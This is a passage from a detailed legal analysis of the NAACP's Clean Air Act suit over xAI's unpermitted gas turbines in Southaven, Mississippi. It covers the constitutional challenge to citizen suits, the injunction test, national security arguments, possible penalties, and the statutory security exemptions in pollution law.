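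The other two reasons still apply to the NAACP. Davis did not have to consider what would happen if the government changed sides, so his opinion doesn't show how he or the others would vote if it did. But treating federal support as essential would give the president the veto that is in dispute. It would also endanger the many citizen suits on which the government takes no position.

### Brown's ruling of 30 October

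Brown refused to dismiss the case and rejected both of xAI's constitutional arguments. Her main reason was that citizens who sue under the act "are not exercising the federal government's executive power" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In her view, such citizens act for themselves, and the penalties they ask for help to remedy their own injuries.

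The part of Brown's explanation about penalties depends on *Laidlaw*, which held that a fine paid to the Treasury can remedy the plaintiffs' injury by deterring further violations. If the Supreme Court overruled that holding, the explanation would still cover a request to shut off the turbines, but not a request for fines.

Her reasoning also undermines the government's narrower argument. If the NAACP is not using executive power, then Congress has not delegated any to it, and the president has none to take back by objecting. This test is simpler than asking, as the judges did in *Riley*, whether the government keeps enough control. It is also easier to reject, because a higher court could hold that suing for a public fine uses executive power no matter who sues.

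xAI had a more sympathetic complaint, which was that it had relied on Mississippi's assurance that the turbines needed no permit. Brown agreed that the state had "fairly notified" the company of its view, Stan reports, but held that the view did not bind the court. A company in that position has some reason to feel unfairly treated, though its reliance on a state agency has little to do with the president's powers.

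### Similar challenges in other courts

The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, made a similar argument before the government did. Its *TN Riverkeeper v. Luttrell PLF Memo in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) asked a court in December 2025 to dismiss a river protection group's Clean Water Act suit, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally given executive power to citizens by letting them seek penalties that go to the Treasury. The plaintiffs had also asked the court to order the defendant to pay their legal costs, which is common in citizen suits and one reason small groups can afford to bring them.

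The foundation has raised related objections in *Tennessee Riverkeeper v. City of Springfield*, another Clean Water Act case, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Appeals from that case, which is in federal court in Middle Tennessee, go to the Sixth Circuit, so the question could reach two appeals courts at about the same time. The Supreme Court is much more likely to take a case when appeals courts disagree.

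Vladeck wrote in June that trial judges had uniformly upheld citizen-suit provisions against Article II objections. Defendants can now cite the Justice Department's support for those objections. Wittenberg reported that the federal government had never before endorsed the argument.

### What could happen on appeal

Higher courts have more choices than simply upholding the law or striking it down, and the choices would have very different effects at Southaven.

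| Possible ruling | The NAACP's suit | Other Clean Air Act citizen suits |
|---|---|---|
| Article II allows citizen suits | Continues in full | No change |
| Citizens may not seek Treasury penalties if the government objects | Continues, but only for a court order | Lose penalties whenever the government objects |
| Citizens may not sue at all if the government objects | Ends | Continue unless the government objects |
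| The citizen-suit provision is unconstitutional | Ends | End |

In the Fifth Circuit, much would depend on which three judges heard the appeal. *Riley* binds any panel, so to rule for the government, the panel would have to explain why citizen suits differ from whistleblower suits. It could use the government's points about history and control to do so. The full court would not be bound by *Riley* on rehearing, and the 2024 count suggests that the NAACP could not rely on a majority there. Davis was already a senior, or semi-retired, judge in 2024. Senior judges normally sit on full-court rehearings only if they served on the original panel, so his side would probably lose one of its seven votes.

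The Supreme Court has moved toward stronger presidential control. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in the summer of 2026, it held that the president may remove the heads of agencies that Congress had meant to be independent. The Court wrote that an agency enforcing a law against private parties exercises executive power, with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". In *The Unitary Executive's Collision Course*, published in Notice & Comment, Indiana University law professor Nicholas Almendares argues that the June motion follows the reasoning of such decisions to its logical conclusion. If enforcement belongs entirely to the president, he writes, it is hard to see how citizen suits could be an exception.

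Almendares's conclusion is too strong on one point. *Slaughter* was about government agencies, whose officials have only the power the government gives them. A person breathing polluted air has an interest in stopping the pollution whether or not an agency exists. But Almendares, who dislikes the result he predicts, is right that the Court's broad language leaves the government plenty of room to argue its case.

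At least four of the justices who sat in *Slaughter* had already shown some interest in the issue. Thomas joined Scalia's dissent in *Laidlaw*. In a 2015 case about Amtrak, Samuel Alito wrote that private parties cannot hold executive power. In *Polansky*, the 2023 whistleblower case, Thomas wrote that there are substantial arguments that whistleblower suits violate Article II, and Kavanaugh, joined by Amy Coney Barrett, agreed that the Court should consider those arguments in a suitable case. Richard Lazarus, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the Court "is more like Scalia's court since he died" and that people who lost cases in which Scalia dissented are now hurrying back with the same arguments.

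Kavanaugh also wrote the passage that may help the NAACP most. In his majority opinion in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about credit reports, he gave the example of a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbor's land in violation of a federal environmental law. The neighbor could "of course" sue, he wrote, but a stranger in Hawaii could not. The NAACP's members in DeSoto County resemble the neighbor much more than the stranger, although the example involves damage to property, not a request for fines. The government quotes a line from two pages later in the opinion, which says that private plaintiffs are not responsible for deciding how aggressively to enforce the law.

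Judging by these writings, penalties are the most vulnerable part of the law. If the Court ruled against penalties alone, it would limit private punishment but still let injured neighbors stop illegal pollution. That would also be a poor result for xAI, which could still lose its turbines. The Court could instead rule against all citizen suits, but it would have to explain why the neighbor in Maine can no longer sue.

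Congress could respond to some of these outcomes. Vladeck proposes amending the Clean Air Act to state that the government's right to join a citizen suit does not include a right to end it. That would settle the dispute over what the act means, but Almendares doubts that it would help much, because an ordinary law cannot overturn a ruling based on Article II. If the Court objected only to fines that go to the Treasury, Congress could redirect the money to the people who live near the polluter.

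## Can national security keep a judge from shutting the turbines down?

It could. Brown called the security rationale irrelevant to the government's request for dismissal, but a judge deciding whether to stop an activity has to weigh the consequences, including those for national defense. A judge also doesn't have to shut down a plant for breaking pollution law. The Supreme Court has twice let the Navy continue training despite environmental lawsuits. xAI's case is weaker than the Navy's, partly because the military is only xAI's customer and partly because Brown could order pollution cuts without interrupting Grok.

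### Where the NAACP's request stands

The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction on 6 May, three weeks after it sued. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported that the injunction would stop the turbines until xAI had permits and "pollution controls".

The hearing Brown had set for 24 August did not take place. By early September she was planning one for October and had told the parties she would not delay it, according to Moltzen. The government complained that the parties were preparing for it without the United States. On 12 October, xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the hearing was "looming", Bot Mutiny reported. But on 24 October Moltzen described the NAACP's request for emergency action as still pending, and Earthjustice's case page listed no ruling on it a month later. The turbines have therefore kept running in the seven months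 since the request.

The delay has given the government time to become a party, so it can now offer evidence about Grok at a hearing. If Stanley testified, the NAACP's lawyers could cross-examine him about what the June motion left out, such as where the Grok Gov Model runs.

Whichever way Brown rules, the losing side can appeal immediately, because federal law exempts preliminary injunction rulings from the usual rule that appeals wait for a final judgment. An injunction would give xAI a quicker route to the Fifth Circuit than it has had so far, and xAI could ask that court to suspend the order during the appeal.

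### The four-part test

In its brief, the NAACP took the test for a preliminary injunction from the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The party asking for the order must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships favors it;
4. the order would be in the public interest.

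The NAACP's prospects on the first part improved greatly on 30 October, when Brown held that the turbines are not mobile sources. Stan reported that she relied on federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. The NAACP also argues that a company claiming an exemption must prove it qualifies, and that the Clean Air Act imposes strict liability, so an honest mistake is no defense. xAI can still contest the facts, but it is hard to see which one would excuse it from needing any permit.

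Irreparable harm is harder to prove. A harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it, and illness caused by pollution is a standard example. The NAACP submitted sworn statements from members who live or lived nearby. Stephanie Norvell lives less than a mile from the plant. She and her husband have both survived cancer and have heart conditions. Tracy Thornton used to relax in his garage with the door open and now keeps it closed. Khadijah Sheard, a nurse who lived within a mile of the plant, has moved away. Robert Tipton, who lives about five miles away, fears that the pollution will aggravate his sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

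Much of this evidence concerns worry and changed habits. A reasonable fear of pollution can give someone the right to sue, but in *Winter* the Supreme Court required irreparable harm to be "likely" and rejected a lower standard under which possible harm was enough. The NAACP tries to show that harm is likely by citing its expert's review of the health research and a federal judge's 2019 finding that fine particulate matter has no safe level. If that finding is right, every extra day of exposure adds some risk, although nobody has measured how much at Southaven.

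xAI told the Fifth Circuit that monitoring data and expert modeling show the turbines have caused no violations of air standards and will cause none, Bot Mutiny reported. That would be a good answer if the NAACP had to prove that the local air was illegal. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the exhaust makes members' existing illnesses more dangerous, because people can suffer harm from air that meets the standards.

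The NAACP quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Amoco Production v. Village of Gambell* (1987) that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages", but the decision as a whole is less helpful to it. The Court refused to halt oil exploration off Alaska because injury to the animals and fish that villagers relied on was unlikely, and it criticized the appeals court for presuming irreparable harm from a violation of law. A closer precedent is *Sierra Club v. Franklin County Power* (2008), in which the Seventh Circuit upheld an order that stopped a company from building a coal plant in Illinois without a valid air permit, although that company had not begun to supply anyone with electricity.

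Timing could also weaken the NAACP's claim of urgency. The group warned in May that ozone would worsen over the summer, which has now ended. The remaining turbines are due to be removed between this month and July 2027, and many will be gone before next summer's smog season is far along. But Brown postponed the hearing, and it would be unfair to hold that delay against the NAACP.

On the third part, xAI says that a shutdown would cost it billions of dollars and disrupt hundreds of millions of users. The NAACP answers that pollution controls are "a cost of doing business", a phrase it takes from the 2019 decision. It adds that xAI chose to run the turbines before it had permits, despite public opposition to its use of turbines in Memphis. Judges often give less weight to a hardship that a company brought on itself. That reasoning applies to xAI's own losses but not to those of its customers,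 who had no say in how xAI powered the data center.

The military's interest is relevant mainly to the fourth part, the public interest. The NAACP can cite a 1986 decision in which the Fifth Circuit wrote that enforcing environmental laws "is in the public interest". The government can answer that national defense is also in the public interest. Brown would have to compare the health risk to residents with the risk to military operations, and the strength of Stanley's evidence would matter in a way it did not on 19 October.

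A large bond could keep an injunction from taking effect. A federal rule calls for the winner of a preliminary injunction to post security, usually a bond, in case the order turns out to be wrong. A bond anywhere near the losses xAI claims would be far beyond the NAACP's means, so the NAACP asked Brown to require none or a nominal amount, as the Fifth Circuit allows. That would be normal in a public-interest case, but it would leave xAI unable to recover its losses if it later won, which gives Brown a reason to be cautious about ordering a complete shutdown.

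### Three Supreme Court precedents

The most useful case for xAI is *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). The Navy used the island of Vieques, off Puerto Rico, for weapons training, and some of its bombs and shells landed in the sea. A trial judge found that this was a discharge of pollutants, which required a permit under the Clean Water Act. He ordered the Navy to apply for one but let the training continue in the meantime. He found that the munitions were not appreciably harming the water and that stopping the exercises would damage national defense.

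The appeals court ordered the Navy to stop until it had a permit. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one, holding that a judge is "not mechanically obligated to grant an injunction for every violation of law". A judge must aim for compliance with the act but may choose how to achieve it. The act also provided for fines and criminal penalties.

The ruling supports much of what xAI would want to argue. The Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision resembles the one in the Clean Water Act, and the violation in both cases is a missing permit. But the Court emphasized that the munitions had not polluted the water, and it reasoned that letting a harmless discharge continue for a while did not defeat the law's purpose of clean water. A large gas plant without catalysts on most of its turbines is not harmless in that sense, even if its effect on particular residents is uncertain. *Romero-Barcelo*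 therefore allows Brown to refuse a shutdown, but the facts that justified a refusal at Vieques are missing at Southaven.

*Winter* is more favorable to the military. The Navy was training sailors off southern California to use a powerful type of sonar to find quiet submarines. Environmental groups said that the sound injured whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. A trial judge allowed the training under several conditions, two of which the Navy challenged. One required ships to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the other required them to reduce its power when the water carried sound unusually far.

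The Supreme Court lifted both conditions. It relied on sworn declarations from senior officers, who explained how the restrictions would interrupt exercises and leave crews unprepared for real submarines. The wider safety zone covered more than a hundred times the area of the 200-yard zone the Navy already used. The Court gave "great deference" to the officers' professional judgment about what the military needed. It said that even if the groups had shown likely harm to the animals, the public interest in realistic training plainly outweighed that harm.

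The government could ask Brown to defer to Stanley in the same way. But the Court added that "military interests do not always trump other considerations". Stanley's declaration is also much less specific about the effect of losing the turbines than the officers were in *Winter*, where they explained how each condition would affect a particular exercise. A judge can defer fully to Stanley's view that Grok is important and still ask for evidence about the electricity.

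The best precedent for the NAACP is *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when biologists discovered the snail darter, a small endangered fish whose habitat the reservoir would destroy. Congress had kept funding the dam, and the authority had spent more than $100 million on the project. The Supreme Court still held, by six votes to three, that the Endangered Species Act required an injunction. It reasoned that Congress had put saving species first, and that judges could not override that choice even if they thought the dam was more valuable. Congress exempted the dam from the act in 1979, and the authority completed it.

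The NAACP makes a similar argument without citing the case, saying that when Congress prohibits something, it "has balanced the equities already". But the Supreme Court distinguished *Hill* in *Romero-Barcelo*. Only an injunction could have saved the snail darter, because filling the reservoir would have violated the Endangered Species Act permanently. A company without a permit can get one, install controls or remove the machines. The NAACP also concedes that courts "need not issue an injunction in all cases". *Hill* still prevents Brown from refusing an injunction because she thinks AI is more valuable than clean air. To refuse one, she has to find that another order would also bring xAI into compliance.

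### Why xAI is in a weaker position than the Navy

In *Romero-Barcelo* and *Winter*, the Navy was the defendant, and the orders would have dictated how officers ran military exercises. Judges are reluctant to issue such orders because the Constitution gives command of the armed forces to the president and judges know little about training sailors. An order against xAI would require a private company to stop running a power plant. The Pentagon could still decide which AI model to use, where to run it and which supplier to hire.

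A private defendant also has a financial motive for invoking national security. The Navy had no product to sell, while xAI serves a large commercial market from the same data center and rents capacity to competitors. A complete exemption from a shutdown would protect all of that business along with the military work. If the Navy's reasoning applied to every company with an important defense contract, many factory owners could rely on it.

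The military's interest still matters, because the fourth part of the test concerns the public, and a serious loss to the armed forces would harm the public no matter who owned the generators. If a private plant were the only source of a component that troops needed that month, a judge would probably let it keep running. But at Southaven the government has to prove that shutting off the turbines would affect military operations at all, whereas in *Winter* the effect on training was obvious because the order restricted the sonar itself.

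The Navy also had to accept some limits. At Vieques it had to apply for a permit, and in California it left the trial judge's other conditions unchallenged. Neither case supports letting xAI run the turbines without conditions.

### How judges treated security claims about offshore wind

In a group of recent cases, the same administration made the opposite request. In August 2025, the Interior Department cited national security among its concerns when it ordered the Danish company Ørsted and its partner to stop building Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. Judge Royce Lamberth in Washington let construction resume a month later, finding that the order was probably arbitrary and that delay could ruin the project.

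On 22 December, the department suspended work on five wind farms along the East Coast, including Revolution Wind. This time it relied on classified Pentagon findings. It said publicly that moving blades and reflective towers can clutter radar screens, hiding real targets and creating false ones. The problem is real, and the military had discussed it with wind developers for years.

The developers sued, and judges let all five projects resume within six weeks:

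| Wind farm | Location | Judge | Date of ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | Rhode Island | Royce Lamberth | 12 January 2026 |
| Empire Wind | New York | Carl Nichols | 15 January 2026 |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | Virginia | Jamar Walker | 16 January 2026 |
| Vineyard Wind | Massachusetts | Brian Murphy | 27 January 2026 |
| Sunrise Wind | New York | Lamberth | 2 February 2026 |

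The judges doubted that the danger wind turbines pose to radar justified stopping construction at once, though they did not find the turbines harmless. That danger comes mainly from operating turbines, but the orders halted the building of new ones. At Vineyard Wind, the department had let finished turbines keep producing power, which Murphy found hard to reconcile with its explanation.

Brown could treat the Pentagon's claims the same way, accepting that Grok matters to the military and then asking why that requires every turbine at Southaven to run without a permit. But the wind developers were challenging decisions by a federal agency, and the judges were reviewing whether it had given rational reasons for them, as it must. Brown would be making her own decision about a remedy, and the government would be asking her not to disturb turbines that are already running. The wind rulings were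 also early decisions by trial judges, which do not bind her.

In the wind cases, judges appointed by presidents of both parties, including Nichols, a Trump appointee, examined a security claim and ruled against the government. Those rulings undercut an argument the government might make, that judges are not equipped to examine such claims.

### Orders short of a shutdown

Brown has options between leaving the turbines alone and turning them all off. These options differ mainly in how soon they would reduce pollution, and some are less useful than they sound because the turbines have little time left.

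A deadline for permits is the closest equivalent to the order in *Romero-Barcelo*, but it would probably come too late. MZX Tech applied for the permanent plant's permit on 22 August 2025 and received it 201 days later, on 11 March 2026. If it applied for a permit for the temporary turbines today and the state took as long, the decision would come in late June 2027, when most of the turbines should already be gone.

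Brown could instead require catalysts on the turbines that lack them. EPA has said they are often designed to remove more than 90% of nitrogen oxides, and xAI already uses them on its smallest machines. But buying and fitting them would take time, and xAI would have little reason to equip a turbine it must remove in March. It might remove the turbine sooner instead.

Limiting the number of turbines would work faster, but the effect would depend on which ones stopped. According to Earthjustice, the six turbines that xAI added in the spring were among the largest on the site. By the plaintiffs' figures, they made up 18% of the 33 turbines that the NAACP counted in May but accounted for about 31% of the estimated nitrogen oxide emissions. Brown could let the turbines with catalysts run freely and allow the others only as backup, or she could cap the plant's total emissions and let xAI decide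 how to meet the cap. She could also order cuts on days when officials forecast high ozone.

An earlier removal date may be the most practical choice. In June, Our Tupelo reported that the permanent plant would be finished early in 2027, according to court documents. The state's schedule allows some temporary turbines to stay until July. Brown could require each turbine to shut down as soon as permanent capacity replaced it, which would be a small burden on xAI if the plant was on time. A court order would also be harder to relax than the state's agreement. The state could extend its dates again, but xAI would risk contempt if it ignored a judge's order.

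Finally, Brown could accommodate the military by exempting the electricity the Grok Gov Model needs, or by delaying the order long enough for the Pentagon to move its work elsewhere. The government would have to tell her how much electricity the model needs. Such an order would protect the interest that Stanley described without also protecting xAI's commercial business. An exemption would be difficult to supervise if military and commercial work share the same machines.

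The Missouri case that the NAACP cites for the cost of pollution controls is a good example of a flexible remedy. Ameren, an electric utility, had upgraded its Rush Island coal plant without the permit that the Clean Air Act required. In 2019, the judge ordered it to get a permit and install equipment to remove sulfur dioxide, and gave it more than four years to do so. Ameren decided to close the plant instead. When the regional grid operator said it still needed the plant to keep the power supply reliable, the judge let the plant run on a limited basis until October 2024, but did not excuse Ameren from complying.

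### What the penalties could amount to

Penalties would not turn off any turbines, so they pose little direct threat to Grok. Brown can impose them only after she finds xAI liable. The U.S. Department of Justice puts the maximum at $124,426 per day of violation, but that figure doesn't settle how many violations to count. As an illustration, the table calculates the penalty for 200 days and compares it with xAI's roughly $20 billion investment in Mississippi.

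| How the violations are counted | Maximum for 200 days | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One violation for the whole plant | $24,885,200 | 0.12% |
| One for each of the three programs the NAACP says xAI violated | $74,655,600 | 0.37% |
| One for each of 57 turbines | About $1.42 billion | 7.1% |

The smallest total would still exceed the $14.25 million that ExxonMobil had to pay in the record citizen suit. For a company of xAI's size, though, it would be a modest price for getting a data center running months early. The NAACP warned Brown that companies might build without permits, hoping they could just "pay a penalty" later.

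The largest total uses a realistic number of turbines. The state's inventory suggests that about 57 or more have been on the site since mid-May, just over 200 days ago. But counting each turbine separately would be awkward for both sides. The NAACP treats the fleet as a single plant to show that it exceeds the major-source threshold. xAI's defense rested on each turbine being a separate mobile machine, and if each needed its own permit, each could bring its own penalty.

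xAI could also dispute the number of days. In *United States v. EME Homer City Generation* (2013), the Third Circuit held that the deterioration program's permit rule applies to building or modifying a plant, not to operating it afterward. On that view, the violation does not start again every day that the turbines run. The NAACP has a partial answer in Mississippi's own rules, which also forbid a company to begin operating until it certifies that it built the plant according to its permit.

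Whatever the maximum is, Brown can set a lower penalty. The act tells judges to consider the size of the business, the penalty's effect on it, its compliance history and good-faith efforts to comply, how long the violation lasted, penalties it has already paid for the same violation, how much it gained by not complying, and how serious the violation was. They may also consider "such other factors as justice may require". Some judges start from the maximum and reduce it, while others start from what the business gained and add to it.

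xAI's strongest argument for a reduction is good faith, since Mississippi told it in writing that it needed no permit. That argument is better for the first 27 turbines than for the rest. By the time xAI brought in the others, it had the NAACP's notice letter and knew that the exemption might not hold up in court. National security is not on the list, but the government could raise it under the last, open-ended factor. It would have to explain how a fine would hurt the military, which would be difficult unless the fine was large enough to affect xAI's ability to operate.

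The company's gain from not complying could increase the penalty. xAI says, to avoid an injunction, that losing the turbines would cost it billions of dollars. If that is true, it has probably also gained a great deal by running them without permits.

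## What national security exemptions does pollution law already contain?

The Clean Air Act lets the president waive some of its requirements for national security reasons, and the main laws on water pollution, hazardous waste and endangered species contain similar exemptions. Most cover only the government's own facilities. One can cover a private plant, but it applies only to limits on hazardous air pollutants, which are at issue in just one part of the NAACP's case. The government also has two energy emergency powers that could in theory apply to the Southaven plant. The U.S. Department of Justice cited none of these provisions in the June motion.

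| Provision | What it covers | Who decides, and on what test | Time limit | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 118(b) | Pollution sources of the executive branch | The president, if an exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States" | One year, renewable | Every January |
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Any stationary source, but only for hazardous-pollutant standards | The president, if control technology is not available and an exemption is in the national security interest | Two years, renewable | For each exemption |
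| Clean Air Act, section 110(f) | A fuel-burning stationary source's duties under a state plan | The president finds an energy emergency at a governor's request; the governor then finds high unemployment or a loss of energy for homes nearby | Four months, once per emergency | None |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Electricity generation that the government orders | The energy secretary, in wartime or an electricity emergency | 90 days if the order conflicts with environmental law, renewable | None |
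| Clean Water Act, section 313 | Pollution sources of the executive branch | The president, on the "paramount interest" test | One year, renewable | Every January |
| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, section 6001 | Waste facilities of the executive branch | The president, on the "paramount interest" test | One year, renewable | Every January |
| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | Actions of federal agencies, including leases and permits for private companies | The defense secretary, if an exemption is necessary for national security; a committee must then grant it | Normally permanent | None |

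### The government's own facilities

Military bases need air permits, just as private factories do. *42 USC 7418* contains both that rule and the exemption from it, section 118(b). The president can exempt a federal source for a year at a time and must give Congress the reasons. Lack of money is a valid reason only if the president asked for the funds and Congress refused. The president can also exempt whole classes of weapons, aircraft and other equipment, but only if the armed forces own or operate them and they are "uniquely military in nature".

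In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court said this exemption was for "certain federal emission sources". The Southaven plant does not qualify because MZX Tech owns it, and selling AI to the Pentagon does not make a company's power plant a federal facility. The computing centers the Pentagon plans to build on military bases might qualify if the government owned the generators. Even then, the president could not use section 118(b) to waive EPA's emission standards for new turbines, because Congress excluded that type of standard.

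The exemptions in the Clean Water Act (*33 USC 1323*) and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main hazardous waste law, also cover only the executive branch. In the 1990s, former workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, brought a citizen suit over the alleged burning of toxic waste there. A judge ruled that EPA's inspection report had to be public unless the president granted an exemption. President Clinton then used the waste law's exemption to free the base from any waste rule that would require it to disclose classified information, and later presidents renewed the exemption annually. The base still had to follow the rules on handling waste. An appeals court ended the workers' case in 1998 under a separate doctrine that protects state secrets.

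### The 2025 exemptions from hazardous-pollutant rules

Section 112(i)(4) is the only security exemption in the Clean Air Act that a private company can receive. Congress first adopted it in 1970, and no president used it until 2025. President Trump then invoked it seven times in one year, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions.

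On 12 March 2025, EPA invited companies to apply by email for presidential exemptions from air pollution rules and gave them until the end of the month. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* lists nine recent rules that the exemptions could cover, all of which the agency was reconsidering. Olalde (2026) obtained 3,000 pages of the emails and reported in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* that the president had approved more than 180 requests by May 2026. By October, the exemptions covered 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, a New York Times investigation by Lipton and Joselow (2026). About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of these facilities.

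An NRDC lawyer listed the exemptions by industry in Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026):

- 71 coal-fired power plants, about a third of the industry;
- 70 chemical plants, including 20 that the president added in July 2026;
- nearly 45% of the commercial plants that sterilize medical equipment;
- every plant that processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore;
- one of the country's two operating copper smelters;
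- every coke plant, where ovens bake coal into fuel for steelmaking.

Each proclamation declared that the necessary technology did not exist "in a commercially viable form". That is doubtful for some plants. According to Just Security, some of the exempted coal plants and sterilizers had already reported emissions low enough to meet the new rules. In October 2025, EPA concluded that coke plants would not face "significant immediate compliance challenges", but six weeks later the president determined that the technology they needed was unavailable. The Just Security author has a side in the litigation, but Lipton and Joselow, who reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents, also found that the equipment was readily available and that the industry gave little detail to support its security claims.

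The companies' best argument concerns the word "available". FMMI, which runs a copper smelter in Arizona, argued in its exemption request that a technology is not available if its cost is wildly out of proportion to its benefits. It added that, to its knowledge, no court had meaningfully interpreted the word in this provision. Some allowance for cost is reasonable, since a control that would bankrupt every plant is available only in theory. But cost cannot explain an exemption for a plant that already meets the standard.

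### Can courts review the exemptions?

Environmental groups have brought five lawsuits, all in the federal trial court in Washington. Twelve groups sued over the coal plant exemptions on 12 June 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The chemical case was filed in October, according to Law360's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services et al v. Donald Trump et al*. Groups challenged the coke exemption in December, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Steel Mill Emissions Exemption Targeted in New Lawsuit* (2025) reported. In January 2026 they challenged the exemptions for 40 sterilizers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump*. The suits were still pending in August, and there appears to have been no ruling since then on whether the exemptions are lawful.

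In its brief in the chemical case, *Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government argues that the Clean Air Act bars judicial review of the president's determination and that a court may not order relief against the president. FMMI had made the related point that Congress provided its own check by requiring a report on each exemption.

The plaintiffs say that the president exceeded the power Congress gave him. Such claims rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass". The government could therefore win even if many of the findings about technology were wrong. If a court ruled that it could not review the findings, the limits Congress wrote would have little effect, because a president could satisfy them by reciting the required words.

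### Could xAI get one of these exemptions?

The Just Security list of industries does not include data centers, and none of EPA's nine rules covers gas turbines. The deadline for requests also passed four months before the first temporary turbines arrived at Southaven. A proclamation for xAI is still possible, however, because EPA, not Congress, set that deadline, and the president added chemical plants more than a year after it passed.

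An exemption would help the company only to a limited extent because it applies only to standards for hazardous pollutants, mainly formaldehyde at Southaven. The NAACP's claims about Mississippi's permit rules and the permit for a major new plant would continue, and either claim could support an order to stop the turbines. An exemption granted now would also probably not excuse earlier violations.

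xAI would have to change its story as well. Only a stationary source can receive the exemption, and the U.S. Code gives that term the same meaning here as in EPA's standards for new plants. The company has argued that its turbines are mobile. Since Brown rejected that argument on 30 October, xAI has less to lose by dropping it in her court, but asking for an exemption would undercut any appeal on the point.

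The finding about technology would be hard to justify honestly. Gas turbines are commonly fitted with oxidation catalysts, which break down formaldehyde and carbon monoxide in exhaust. xAI could argue that it cannot fit them to trailer-mounted machines before the machines have to leave, but that argument is about delay and expense rather than availability. Some of the duties in the NAACP's hazardous-pollutant claim, such as getting approval before construction and keeping records, require no control technology.

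The security finding would be easier, because Stanley has already sworn that the military needs Grok, and the president could attach that declaration to a proclamation. The finding that technology is unavailable would be weaker, but that might not stop the administration, which readily made such findings in 2025.

### Energy emergencies

Section 110(f) could affect permit claims that a hazardous-pollutant exemption would not. It allows a governor to suspend part of a state implementation plan for one plant. The owner must apply, and the state must give notice and an opportunity for a public hearing before the governor petitions the president. The president must then find an energy emergency so severe that a suspension may be necessary and other responses may be inadequate. President Trump's general declaration of an energy emergency in January 2025 did not follow these steps.

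Governor Reeves supports xAI and might be willing to ask. But he would also have to find that there is a temporary emergency near the plant involving high unemployment or a loss of energy that homes need, and that a suspension would help. The Southaven turbines supply a data center, so switching them off would not cut power to homes. To meet the unemployment condition, a shutdown would have to eliminate a great many local jobs. EPA could disapprove the suspension, which could last four months at most.

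Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is a more promising option for xAI. It lets the energy secretary order a plant to generate electricity during a war, or when a sudden rise in demand or a shortage creates an emergency. If obeying the order means breaking an environmental law, the plant's owner is not liable, and Congress specifically ruled out citizen suits. Such an order could come much closer to giving xAI what the government sought in the June motion.

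The secretary may require generation only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and must keep environmental harm as low as practicable. Each order expires within 90 days. To renew one, the secretary has to consult the relevant environmental agency and usually adopt the conditions that agency considers necessary. An order protects a company only for what it does to comply, so xAI would still face claims over building the plant and running it before the order.

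It is doubtful that Colossus 2's need for power counts as an emergency. The shortage would affect one customer, and it would exist because a judge had stopped that customer from running turbines without permits. The government could reply that Congress included sudden demand as a ground for an emergency, which fits a new data center well, and that the war with Iran satisfies the separate wartime condition.

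The administration has already used the power broadly, ordering coal plants to keep running past their planned closures. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department also let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers. The department issued that order to relieve the public grid during a brief crisis, whereas the Southaven turbines serve a private customer every day. No such order for xAI appears in the June motion.

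### The endangered-species exemption for Gulf oil

The most recent new use of a security exemption came on 31 March 2026, when a committee of senior officials excused oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico from rules meant to keep federal decisions from wiping out protected species. Congress created the committee in 1978, after *TVA v. Hill* stopped the Tellico Dam. The committee had granted only two earlier exemptions, in 1979 and 1992, neither for national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

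The committee normally has to compare a project with its alternatives and weigh the benefits. But it "shall grant" an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security, although Congress did not make clear whether the usual procedure still applies. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones through 2029. One species at risk is the Rice's whale. Scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 remained.

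The defense secretary's reasons resemble the government's position on xAI. The secretary argued that lawsuits threatened an industry that supplies the military, but acknowledged that oil production was not facing a halt at the time. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program quotes the secretary as saying the exemption was necessary "to eliminate the threat of vacatur", meaning a court ruling canceling the environmental approval for drilling. Several groups have sued over the exemption.

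This precedent helps xAI politically more than legally. It shows that the administration will use a security exemption to protect private companies from litigation. But the NAACP has made no claim about endangered species, and the Clean Air Act contains no similar provision that gives the defense secretary the final decision.

### Do the written exemptions rule out an unwritten one?

The NAACP says that "there is no national security exemption to these Clean Air Act claims". This is correct for the permit claims but slightly too broad overall, because the exemption in section 112(i)(4) could in principle cover the hazardous-pollutant claim.

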